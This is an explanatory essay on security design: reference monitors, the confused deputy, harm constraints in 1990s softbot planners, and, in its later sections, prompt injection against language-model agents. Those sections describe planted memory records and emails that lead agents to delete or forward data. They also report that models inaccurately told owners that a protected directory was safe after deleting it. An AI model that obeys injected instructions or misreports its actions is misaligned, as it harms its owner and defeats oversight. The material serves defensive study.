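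This also affects proofs like the one for seL4. Refinement preserves every safety property of the abstract version in the detailed one, but it may not preserve secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice left unspecified. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement because it does only what the original allowed, yet it reveals the secret. A proof of secrecy carries over to the code only if secrecy is defined in a form that refinement preserves.

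A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. "No sending after reading the secret file" is a safety property, and if it covers every channel, the program can't leak the file. The rule also stops a program that reads the list and then sends Adams a harmless weather forecast. But stopping a program can itself reveal secret information. Suppose Baker's program reads the target list and tries to send a message only if the list contains a certain harbor. The monitor stops the program only in that case, so if Baker can find out whether it is still running, he learns whether the harbor is on the list.

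Another approach is to let the enforcement mechanism use more than one run of the program. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different levels of secrecy. The copy that produces the public output never receives the secret data, so its output can't depend on it. The extra runs require more computing, and a program that legitimately needs the secret to produce a public answer will produce a wrong one.

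Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, studied mechanisms that enforce policies comparing several runs of a system by correcting its output. If a fixed number of copies run side by side, their method can enforce many such policies, and they tested a prototype on one that requires a system to look the same to a public observer whatever its secrets are. When runs come one after another with no limit on their number, as when a fitness tracker uploads health data every day, they prove that no algorithm can enforce every such policy. They offer weaker guarantees instead, such as one that ensures only that the current session will end acceptably.

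### The confused deputy

Access control is the kind of policy that monitors enforce best, but even there a monitor can allow something nobody wanted. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept a record of which language features people used. It wrote this record to a file called STAT in its home directory, SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

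Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler requested write access to it. The operating system checked the request and allowed it because the compiler could write to files in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, and the system would have refused if he had tried to open it himself, but he got the compiler, which had more rights, to change it for him. The compiler was not hostile, though its user may have been, whereas Baker's forecasting program is hostile and misuses the rights of the honest person running it. A language-model agent is in the same position as the compiler when it uses its owner's permissions to follow instructions hidden in an attacker's email.

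Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions because the user ran it, and its own permission to write in SYSX. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which one a request relied on. Anderson's rule that a routine may access only what its caller may access would have protected the billing file, but it would also have prevented the compiler from recording statistics for users who couldn't write to STAT.

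Hardy considers several repairs inside the compiler. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory's name didn't exist when programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users may have good reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another. The debugging code was correct until the company gave the compiler an extra permission, and finding the problem then would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

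Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Soon some programs needed more than two, and other kinds of permission besides file access needed the same treatment. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

### Requests that carry their own authority

Hardy's solution is the capability, the unforgeable ticket described earlier, which identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The company gives the compiler one ticket, for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output hands over a ticket for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses its own ticket to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, so it needs no file names and no general permission to write in SYSX. The user cannot direct the output to the billing file because he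 has no ticket for it.

At Tymshare, the user's request supplied a file name, the compiler's permissions supplied the authority, and the operating system combined the two only when it made its check. With a capability, whoever chooses the file must also have the right to use it. Capabilities also limit what Baker's forecasting program can do when Adams runs it, because Adams can give it a ticket for the weather file alone instead of all his permissions.

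Capabilities have to replace the older permissions for this to work. If the compiler keeps its general right to open files in SYSX by name, a user can still trick it. Hardy says some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both. He also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems, but he gives no figures, and he was a senior architect at the company that made KeyKOS, a capability system.

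A program with several tickets can also use the wrong one by mistake. A faulty compiler could write debugging output over its own statistics, although it still couldn't touch the billing records. Passing on or withdrawing tickets raises the problems of copying and revocation, which Redell's intermediate objects address. Capabilities don't stop covert channels, because a program with a ticket for the target list can still send signals by affecting the computer's speed.

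### The rule and the intention

The automaton for the secret file works only if its "send" step includes every way of sending, and Schneider leaves the policy writer to find them all. He recommends treating a formal policy like any other piece of engineering, by proving what follows from it, testing it on particular scenarios, or running it as a prototype. These methods can show that a rule has unexpected results, but a person still has to recognize that the results are wrong.

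Even a complete list of a program's steps doesn't include the reasons for them. Tymshare's policy allowed the compiler to write to files in SYSX, but the company meant for it to record statistics there. A capability for STAT alone comes much closer to that intent, but it still doesn't specify what the compiler should write. A faulty compiler could fill the file with nonsense, and every write would be authorized.

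Lampson made the same point about the service that doesn't perform as advertised. He saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program itself. A monitor can enforce a user's intention only to the extent that somebody has turned it into rules about steps the monitor can observe.

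## Harm checks inside the planners of 1990s software agents

A reference monitor checks a program's steps one at a time and has no record of their purpose. A program that plans its own steps toward a goal can work out the whole sequence before running any of it, so its designer can build rules about harm into the planning. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, proposed such a design in 1994 for the software agents their group was building.

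### Softbots and planners

The group called its agents softbots, short for software robots. A softbot pursues a goal by issuing commands to a software environment and interpreting the results. Some commands change the environment, such as Unix's compress, which shrinks a file, while others only gather information, such as ls, which lists the files in a directory. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a softbot called Rodney. A user could ask Rodney to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week, and it would work out the commands.

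The method comes from classical planning. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes its standard form. A planning problem consists of the facts true at the start, a goal, and the available actions. Each action lists its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In a simplified description, the command "rm paper.tex," which deletes a file, requires that paper.tex exist, makes it false that paper.tex is a file, and lowers disk use. Any fact that the action doesn't list as changing stays the same.

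The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Planners like Rodney's work backward. They pick a goal that the plan doesn't yet achieve and add an action that would achieve it. That action's preconditions then become subgoals. If one action would undo a fact that another needs, the planner has to reorder the actions or change the plan. When it runs out of options, it backtracks to an earlier choice and tries something else.

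Planners of this kind can be sound, meaning that every plan they produce achieves its goal. Etzioni and Weld explain in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994) that soundness isn't enough, because plans that achieve the same goal can have different side effects. A softbot asked to bring disk use below 90 percent might delete irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. Etzioni and Weld think the greatest danger comes from the softbot's ability to plan.

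Rodney's designers had already dealt with a smaller version of the problem. If a user asks a planner to find the file named "core-dump" and then delete it, the planner could meet the first goal by renaming paper.tex to "core-dump", and the next step would destroy the paper. Rodney's goal language therefore had a separate label for goals that the planner must achieve by looking, without changing the facts in question. Users could also apply a "hands-off" label to forbid plans that delete any file, but this ruled out ordinary cleanup, such as deleting a file safely backed up on tape.

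### The dont-disturb constraint

Weld and Etzioni (1994) named *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They consider several ways to give an agent an idea of harm. One is a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world, but the agent must then search for the best plan and, in the worst case, examine every plan. Requiring the agent to prove each action harmless in a general logic of time also takes too much computation. Engineers could instead build safe reactions into an agent that doesn't plan, but they would have to redo the work for every goal and for every user with a different notion of harm.

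Their own proposal is less expressive but cheaper. The user gives the planner a statement that its actions must not make false. To protect files that nobody has backed up, the user writes:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or," and f stands for anything. The statement is false only for something that is neither on tape nor still a file on the disk. The agent may therefore delete a file that is on tape, but not one that exists only on the disk.

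The formal definition compares each later state of the world with the starting state. Let W₀ describe the world at the start, let A₁ to Aₙ be the plan's actions in order, and let Wⱼ describe the world after action Aⱼ. C is the protected statement, and θ is a substitution that replaces its variables with particular things, such as f with paper.tex. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every θ:

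if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. If C holds for something at the start, it must still hold for that thing after every step. If the planner leaves the order of some actions open, every permitted order must meet this requirement.

An agent that obeys this rule creates no new violations, but it doesn't have to repair old ones. For example, if C requires all of a user named Gore's files to be unreadable to others and one is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study a stricter rule, in which a condition must be false throughout the plan. If one of Gore's files were readable at the start, no plan could satisfy the stricter rule.

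Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker rule partly so that constraints could never contradict one another. The agent can satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing. For example, if an owner forbids the agent to make any file readable and also forbids it to make any readable file unreadable, the agent just can't change whether a file is readable. For ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over some period, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set is consistent.

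In Schneider's terms, dont-disturb is a safety property, because no later step can make up for a violation.

### The violation test and the four repairs

The planner checks each effect of an action against every dont-disturb constraint before adding the action to the plan. The check computes the conditions under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint protects P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false, the constraint breaks only if Q is also false, so the check returns "not Q." It returns "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint and "false" if it never can.

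Each call to the test takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts in the action's effects and c is the number of terms in a constraint written as "or" clauses joined by "and." An action with three effects and a constraint with two terms would need about six comparisons. The test can be too strict when an effect contains a variable that the planner hasn't yet given a value. The plans remain safe, but the planner may miss some that would have worked. Weld and Etzioni believe that removing this flaw would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

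If the test returns anything but "false," the planner must choose one of four repairs:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action. For example, a plan may create a temporary file and later delete it, because that file didn't exist at the start either.
- Confront: some effects occur only under a condition. Unix's mv command, which renames a file, destroys another file if that one already has the new name. The planner may add mv if it also adopts the subgoal that no such file exists when the command runs.
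- Evade: the planner takes the condition that the test returned and arranges for it to be false after the action. It works out what must be true beforehand to guarantee this, and adopts that as a subgoal.
- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and backtracks.

### Deleting paper.tex

In Weld and Etzioni's example, the goal is to reduce disk use, the constraint protects files that are not on tape, and paper.tex exists only on the disk.

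1. The planner considers adding "rm paper.tex," which would free some space.
2. The command makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, so the protected statement now depends on its other half. The test returns "not written.to.tape(paper.tex)." Deleting the file breaks the constraint unless it is on tape.
3. The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start.
4. It can't confront the effect either, because rm deletes the file unconditionally.
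5. It can evade the effect if paper.tex is on tape after the deletion. Deleting a file from the disk doesn't change the tape, so the file must be on tape beforehand. The planner adopts this as a subgoal and looks for an action that achieves it, such as a command that copies files to tape. The plan is now to archive the file and then delete it.
6. If the planner can't archive the file, it refuses to add the deletion and looks for other ways to free space, such as compressing large files.

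If every way of fulfilling a user's request destroys protected files, the agent should refuse, because dont-disturb constraints outrank direct orders. The planner can add a step to archive files before deleting them because it chooses the actions, whereas a check outside the softbot could block the deletion but would not plan a backup.

Most of the repairs take little computation. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting description. The constraints' effect on the search as a whole is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, which may speed up the search, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop.

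### Cleaning up afterward

Some rules need to hold only at the end. A softbot may have to uncompress old mail files to search them, but it should compress them again when it finishes. Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint expresses this. With G as the user's goal, a plan satisfies restore(C) if for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

A restore constraint applies only to the final state Wₙ, and the second alternative makes an exception where the goal requires the change. If a user asks for an uncompressed copy of a file in place of the compressed one, the agent doesn't compress it again. A user's orders therefore take priority over restore constraints but not over dont-disturb constraints.

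The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then runs the violation test on each action in the plan and adds a cleanup goal for each protected fact that an action changed. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it moves on to the next. Cleanup can create new messes, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner also tests the actions it adds during cleanup.

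This procedure can fail even when a tidy plan exists. In the first phase, the planner may choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another action would have achieved the same goal cleanly. Reconsidering that choice could mean searching every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute to most actions in kitchens and file systems being reversible. They also conjecture that a planner can usually pursue cleanup goals in any order without undoing earlier ones.

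A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce restore, because restore is not a safety property. The planner can enforce it because the plan already includes the final compression when the first command runs, but this works only if the plan runs to its end.

### What the planner has to know

The design adopts the standard assumptions of classical planning. The agent starts with complete and correct information, only the agent changes the world, and each action happens all at once with predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni also require every action's description to list everything the action changes, because the planner has no general rules for working out further consequences.

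Much of the protection depends on that last requirement. Suppose the command that archives paper.tex overwrites whatever was on the tape, including the only copy of a file that Adams deleted last month. If the command's description lists this effect, the violation test will detect it and the planner will look for another tape. If the person who wrote the description left it out, the planner will destroy Adams's file when it archives paper.tex.

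Weld and Etzioni present their proposal as an illustration, not as the right way to formalize harm. Their open questions include whether constraints like these represent harm properly, how an agent could weigh one harm against another without the heavy computation of decision theory, and how the work relates to the broader study of software safety. They consider the most important question to be how to drop the assumptions of complete information and a static world.

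Weld and Etzioni also want an agent to use valuable resources sparingly, but finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every possible plan. Asimov's rule about inaction raises further problems. An agent that prevents people from harming themselves has no record of what they are trying to do, so it might undo their work or tidy up before they have finished. It might also neglect its orders and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Weld and Etzioni expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

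When Etzioni and Weld wrote about softbot safety for *Communications of the ACM* in July 1994, they called their ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented." The favorable estimates of computational overhead come from analyzing the algorithm.

### Planning without complete information

No softbot can hold a complete description of the Internet, or even of a large file system. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner that doesn't need one. A classical planner treats any fact missing from its description as false. XII can also treat a fact as unknown, and it can run commands to find out more while it is still planning.

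XII also records where its information is complete. After listing every file in the directory /tex, it records that the list is complete, so any file not on the list isn't in the directory. These records let XII handle goals about "all the files" in a place and avoid repeated searches. Golden and colleagues gave a softbot 22 file-handling problems, 13 of them solvable. With these records, the softbot examined 420 plans and executed 55 steps. Without them, it examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps, and failed to finish eight problems within the 100-second limit.

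The experiment measured speed, not safety, but the third truth value matters for a constraint like the one on backups. If the softbot has no information about whether paper.tex is on tape, a careful planner has to check the tape or assume the file isn't there. Golden and colleagues still assumed that XII's information is correct and that nobody else changes things without its knowledge. They report that in practice the softbot relaxed these assumptions by giving its stored facts expiry dates and recovering from errors caused by wrong information.

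Backtracking in the search can't restore a file the softbot has deleted with an irreversible command like rm, and Golden and colleagues note that exploring one option can make a solvable goal unsolvable. Running commands during planning also loses part of the advantage of a check inside the planner, because the softbot acts before it has the whole plan.

Golden (1998), in *Leap Before You Look*, describes PUCCINI, a later planner that controlled the Internet Softbot. PUCCINI went further in this direction, since it could run an action without first establishing that it would have the desired effect. Golden argued that an agent in a real environment often can't get enough information to be sure. The violation test, by contrast, relies on effects that the planner can predict.

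In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) took up the problem for agents that plan with Markov decision processes, which model choices with uncertain outcomes. They added four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behavior, and modified the standard algorithms so that the agent's policy would obey them. They proved their algorithm correct and reported results from a real deployment. The agent still applies these constraints while it computes what to do.

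Klassen and colleagues tried to avoid listing harms in advance. One of their methods ranks plans higher if they leave other agents able to reach their own goals. In their example, a robot truck spills oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter those squares. Driving straight to a factory cuts the animals off from three possible goals, while a plan that cleans some squares cuts them off from only one. But the planner can count only changes that its planning description can express. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually write these descriptions by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects.

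### Anderson's requirements applied to the planner

Inside the planner, the violation test comes close to complete mediation, because it checks every action the planner adds against every dont-disturb constraint. But the test runs before Rodney's commands reach the executor, the separate component that sends them to Unix. Users could also bypass the planner for some commands by writing procedures that named those commands directly and left the rest to the planner. The sample procedure for printing, for instance, uses the planner to find the user's preferred printer and then runs the print command itself. A test that runs only when the planner adds an action would miss a deletion written into such a procedure.

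The time between planning and execution leaves another gap:

| Time | Event | Planner's record | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The softbot archives paper.tex | on tape | current version |
| 9:05 | Adams adds a chapter to paper.tex | on tape | old version |
| 9:06 | The softbot deletes paper.tex | on tape | old version |

Adams loses the chapter even though the plan passed the test. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Repeating the test at 9:06 wouldn't help if the softbot only checked its own record, which would still show the file on tape. The softbot would have to compare the tape with the disk just before deleting the file, and prevent anyone from editing the file in between.

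The constraints, the test and the planner's records are all parts of the same agent, with no boundary between them to prevent tampering. A softbot can run commands that change files, and Etzioni and colleagues list the ability to copy itself to another machine among a Unix softbot's features. An owner could use dont-disturb to protect the softbot's own files, much as the descriptor register protects the table that controls it. But the planner would enforce that constraint only against effects that appeared in its action descriptions.

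Weld and Etzioni had less reason than Anderson to worry about deliberate tampering, because they were not designing against a hostile planner. Their planner would destroy files because it had no rule against doing so, and adding one was a reasonable response. But false information can defeat the test even if nobody alters the test itself. If someone puts an incorrect entry in the softbot's records, showing that paper.tex is on tape, the test will allow the softbot to delete it. The Burroughs 6700 had a similar weakness in its exposed descriptors.

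The test itself is easy to verify because it is short, the amount of computation it needs is known, and dont-disturb is defined exactly enough for someone to prove that the test implements it. But the trusted computing base is much larger than the test. It also includes the search that keeps an archiving step ahead of a deletion, the softbot's records of the world, and the description of every command the softbot can use. Rodney had descriptions of more than forty Unix commands, and its designers were writing many more.

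Errors in those command descriptions are hard to find. Etzioni and colleagues treat a failed command as a sign that either its description or the softbot's picture of the world is wrong. But an effect omitted from the description causes no failure, so the planner marks the goal as achieved and the softbot's records show every constraint as satisfied.

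## Why security engineers do not let a component police itself

The softbot's harm test and its commands relied on the same records, so one false entry about a backup could defeat both. Security engineers expect this kind of failure whenever a component checks its own actions. Their argument for putting the check elsewhere has three premises:

1. The component may be hostile, or an attacker may take control of it.
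2. Whoever controls the component can also reach any check that the component controls, and can change it, skip it or give it false information.
3. The component is too large for anyone to establish that attackers can't take control of it.

If all three are true, the check works while the component behaves well but may fail when the component misbehaves, which is when its owner needs the check. The owner should therefore put the check where the component can't affect it.

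A check counts as external if the untrusted component does not control it, even when the check is inside that component. The checks that Wahbe and colleagues put inside untrusted modules are external in this sense. No other monitor checks a security kernel, so it does police itself. Engineers accept this only because a kernel can be small enough to verify.

### The price of an exemption

A component that polices itself is exempt from the monitor, so by Anderson's rule the whole component becomes "part of the security apparatus" and must meet the same requirements as the monitor.

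Anderson would accept a component that polices itself in one case. The Air Force could run a secure query system on its existing Honeywell machines, with the check built into the query program. The check would have to cover every reference to the database. Users could have only the query facilities and could not write programs, which would leave a malicious user few ways to attack the query program.

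The main remaining risk was a trap door that turned off the check. Anyone who designed the query program, or designed or maintained the operating system underneath it, would therefore need a clearance and a record of the highest reliability. Anderson could accept a self-policing component because the users could do very little to it and the Air Force would vet the people who built it.

### Errors that the check shares

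Even without an attacker, a component's own check can be much weaker than it looks. For example, if a component performs 10,000 actions and gets 2 percent of them wrong, it makes 200 errors. A separate check that misses 1 percent of errors would let 2 of them through.

Suppose the check uses the component's own information, so that whatever misled the component also misleads the check in 90 percent of cases. The check then lets 180 of the 200 errors through. Making it better at catching the other 20 can't bring the total below 180. To catch any of those 180, the check needs information from another source.

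These percentages also hold only if errors happen by chance. An attacker who finds one input that misleads both the component and its check can use that input every time. If the check is separate, the attacker generally has to find a second flaw.

### An ordinary program

Ghostscript, the PostScript viewer that Janus confined, meets all three premises. Its developers were not hostile, but opening a stranger's PostScript document means running a stranger's code. If they had added a rule that documents may write only to one directory, it would have been a few lines among more than 60,000. A document that exploited a bug elsewhere in the program to write into the viewer's memory could have changed the permitted directory or turned off the rule, and nobody could inspect the whole program thoroughly enough to be sure it had no such bugs. Janus ran in a separate process, so the same document could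 take over the viewer completely without being able to change the policy.

The operating systems of 1972 had a similar weakness. According to Anderson, their designers had not worried about it because they considered it unrealistic that anyone in the commercial world would deliberately attack a system. He saw little chance of making such a system secure afterward, because without a consistent set of principles nobody could tell which parts needed controls.

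### The 1994 planner

The premises about hostility and size apply only weakly to Weld and Etzioni's planner. The planner had no motive to evade its dont-disturb test, and the test was short. The danger was that the planner would make a mistake, and it makes sense to catch mistakes inside the planner because it can then look for a better plan.

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish this kind of check from protection. Some systems of their day, such as IBM's Disk Operating System for the System/370, did nothing to keep a determined user from any of the stored data. These systems often had many features that prevented mistakes, perhaps enough that any breach was likely deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought it would be wrong to claim that the systems provided any security. By their definition, dont-disturb prevents mistakes but does not protect against attackers.

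The planner was also hard for an outsider to redirect. Its goals came from the user in a formal language, and it treated the output of commands as facts about files. An attacker could give it false facts, but if paper.tex had contained a request to delete every other file, the planner would not have adopted that request as a goal.

### Prompt injection

Language models don't have this separation between purposes and facts. A language model produces text piece by piece from the text it has received so far, using billions of numbers set during training. In an agent, the surrounding software combines the owner's standing instructions (called the system prompt), the user's request, stored notes, and documents or tool results into one sequence for the model. Markers show where each part begins, but anyone who can write one of the parts can include a claim of authority in it.

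Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to give the model instructions. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the owner's. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded file. Suppose Adams asks an agent to summarize his email, and Baker has sent him a message that tells the agent to forward the target list. If the model treats Baker's text as a request, it issues a tool call, and the software sends the list with Adams's permissions.

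All three premises hold for such an agent. Baker's text reaches the model without any software bug. If Adams tells the agent to watch for suspicious requests, the model processes that instruction together with Baker's email, where Baker can claim that forwarding the list is routine. Nobody knows how to prove how a large model will respond to every possible text.

The agent is also the opposite of Anderson's query system, because anyone who can email Adams can give the agent input that can work like a program.

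### An experiment with planted instructions

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions of this kind. The study first appeared in August 2026, and the results below come from an October revision that withdrew several of its main claims.

In the main experiment, the model manages files in a workspace and has a tool that deletes them. The system prompt tells it to consult its memory and does not forbid deletion. One memory record says that a project directory must be preserved. Leong planted another record that claims authority to order a cleanup, using 50 wordings, and ran each wording ten times on each of 29 endpoints (models reached by name through an online gateway). This produced 14,294 valid trials. The deletion tool was simulated, so each trial recorded what the model tried to do.

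The result depends heavily on which attempts count as harmful:

| What counts as harmful | Average across the 29 endpoints | Endpoints above 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A deletion that names the protected directory | 1.2 percent | 4 |
| A deletion of the protected directory or of a directory that contains it | 12.9 percent | 13 |
| Any deletion | 20.2 percent | 16 |

Leong chose the narrowest rule before collecting the data and switched to the middle one after seeing them, which would normally be a reason to prefer the narrow rule. But models often asked to delete the whole workspace, which contained the protected directory, and under the narrow rule, this counted as leaving the directory alone. The middle rule seems closer to what an owner would care about. The rate under the middle rule is below 0.1 percent without a planted record.

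The models' own accounts of these deletions were unreliable. Two other models read the responses from 1,647 trials where the deletion covered a directory containing the protected one. In 62 percent of these trials, the response both reported a deletion and stated or implied that the protected directory was safe. Some responses ran over several messages, so the two statements may have come at different points, but an owner who relied on the agent's report would still often have been misled.

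It is debatable whether these calls were unauthorized, because the system prompt permitted deletion and the conflict was between two records in memory. Leong ran a separate test in which the system prompt explicitly prohibited deletion. GPT-5.1 wrote 50 new attack wordings, so that the researcher did not choose them, and Leong ran them on 15 endpoints. The endpoints made the forbidden call in 132 of 7,500 trials, or 1.76 percent. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, accounted for 120 of the 132, and twelve endpoints never made the call. The rate was much lower than in the earlier test, but the wordings had changed along with the system prompt, so the prohibition may not explain the whole drop. Leong also warns that the way this test ended the conversation can stop some models from carrying out even an authorized deletion.

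### Asking the model to check first

An owner can tell the model to inspect the record before acting, but GPT-4.1-mini still deleted the files in almost every trial. The August version of the study reported that it detected the fabricated claim in 98.7 percent of trials and deleted the files in 99.3 percent. The detection figure is unreliable because the scoring only looked for certain phrases, so a response that found "no indication" of a fabricated claim counted as a detection. When Leong repeated the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in all 150 trials, and there was no trial in which both judging models found that its response had treated the claim as fabricated.

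In a new experiment with ten endpoints, the models issued the deletion in 704 of 1,500 trials (47 percent) without an instruction to inspect the record, and in 509 of 3,000 (17 percent) with one. GPT-5.4 went from deleting every time to never deleting, so inspection can help a great deal.

It also depended on details that an owner could easily get wrong. Leong tested two versions of the instruction. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with one version and in all 150 with the other, which was longer and ended by telling the model to go on with the user's request. Both judges found doubt about the planted claim in only 25 of the 509 responses that led to deletion. In the other 484, whatever led the model to delete the files had usually also led it to accept the record when it inspected it. These figures leave out the many deletions that inspection had already prevented, so they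 aren't a clean measure of how often the model's inspection and its decision fail together.

Inspection also produced false alarms. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion of a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

An attacker can also choose the wording. GPT-5.5 never deleted anything when the planted record used dramatic headings and claims of emergency authority, but it deleted in 84 percent of trials when the record was worded as a calm request for a routine cleanup of temporary files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewordings, but it deleted in 69 percent of trials when the instruction appeared as the third item in a dull list of tasks.

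### The same problem with an outside monitor

Leong then built a reference monitor with two checks outside the model. The first controls what enters the model's memory. Every legitimate record carries a tag computed from its text and a secret key, and the software discards any record without a valid tag before the model receives it. The second check controls deletions. The software issues a token for one directory, never shows it to the model, and compares the path in each tool call with the token's scope. Leong tested the monitor on a real directory tree, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the files before and after each trial.

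The first check rejected all 750 invalid records, which Leong had forged, altered, left untagged, or submitted after they had expired or already been used once. No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials. These totals are less impressive than they sound because the 750 trials with invalid records ended before any model ran, and a check that compares tags will always reject a wrong one if its code is correct. Leong therefore describes the experiment as a test that the software works, not as an estimate of how well it would resist attackers who adapt.

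The 600 trials that reached a model are more informative because the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the token's scope. The second check blocked them all. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a symbolic link inside the permitted directory that led out of it. A check that only read the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Garfinkel had run into the same problem in Janus, and moving a check outside the component doesn't solve it.

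The monitor failed to stop a different attack. In 42 trials, the planted instruction arrived in a record with a valid tag and asked for a deletion inside the directory the token covered, and the deletion went through in 31. This is the confused deputy problem, because the agent had the authority and the attacker supplied the request. Nothing in the tool call distinguished the deletion from one the owner wanted.

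Authorized deletions succeeded in only 120 of 150 trials, largely because a limit on output length cut off some of Claude Sonnet 5's calls. Raising the limit increased successful authorized deletions to 144, but it also increased the attacker's successes from 31 to 36 of 42.

Complete mediation was also a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-running tool that was missing from the monitor's list of tools to check. The calls had no effect because the test software returned a dummy result, but on a real system the monitor might not have covered them.

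Leong worked alone and has not released the code or data, and no one else has replicated the results, so the exact rates deserve caution. The monitor's results depend less on trust in the study because they mostly follow from how the monitor works.

### Resistance that developers report

Developers train these models to resist injection and publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

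TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05 percent of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77 percent of indirect ones. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not measure the chance of a real breach.

Attack success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. The technology site VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79 percent by the eighth, so evidently they were not,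 and some targets must have been much harder than others.

Anthropic has also tested its models in browser use with and without added safeguards, against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time with the model alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards, so the model's own resistance provided only part of the protection.

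These rates help estimate how often attacks will succeed, but they support a weaker claim than a monitor does. If Leong's second check is correct, no model output can cause the deletion of a file outside the token's scope. Zero successes in 129 scenarios shows only that those attacks failed. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Anderson had the same objection to tiger teams. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

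### The end-to-end objection

An outside monitor often lacks the information to judge whether an action is right. Leong's monitor could verify that a deletion was inside the permitted directory, but not that it was wrong, because that depended on what the owner had asked for. This suggests that the check belongs in the agent, which has the request, the documents and the history of the task.

Computer scientists call a general version of this reasoning the end-to-end argument. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the ends of a communication system, so building them into the network can't be enough.

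The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Even if the network checks every message, the file can be damaged when A reads it from disk, when a program copies it in memory, or when B writes it to disk. So the program at B should read the copy back from disk, compute a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's whole contents), and send it to A. If this checksum doesn't match the original file's, the program tries again. This catches errors from every step, however reliable the network is.

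"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which programmers relied on the network's checks. A checksum protected each message as it travelled between gateway computers, but nothing protected it inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The fault damaged source files of an operating system that passed through the gateway repeatedly, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

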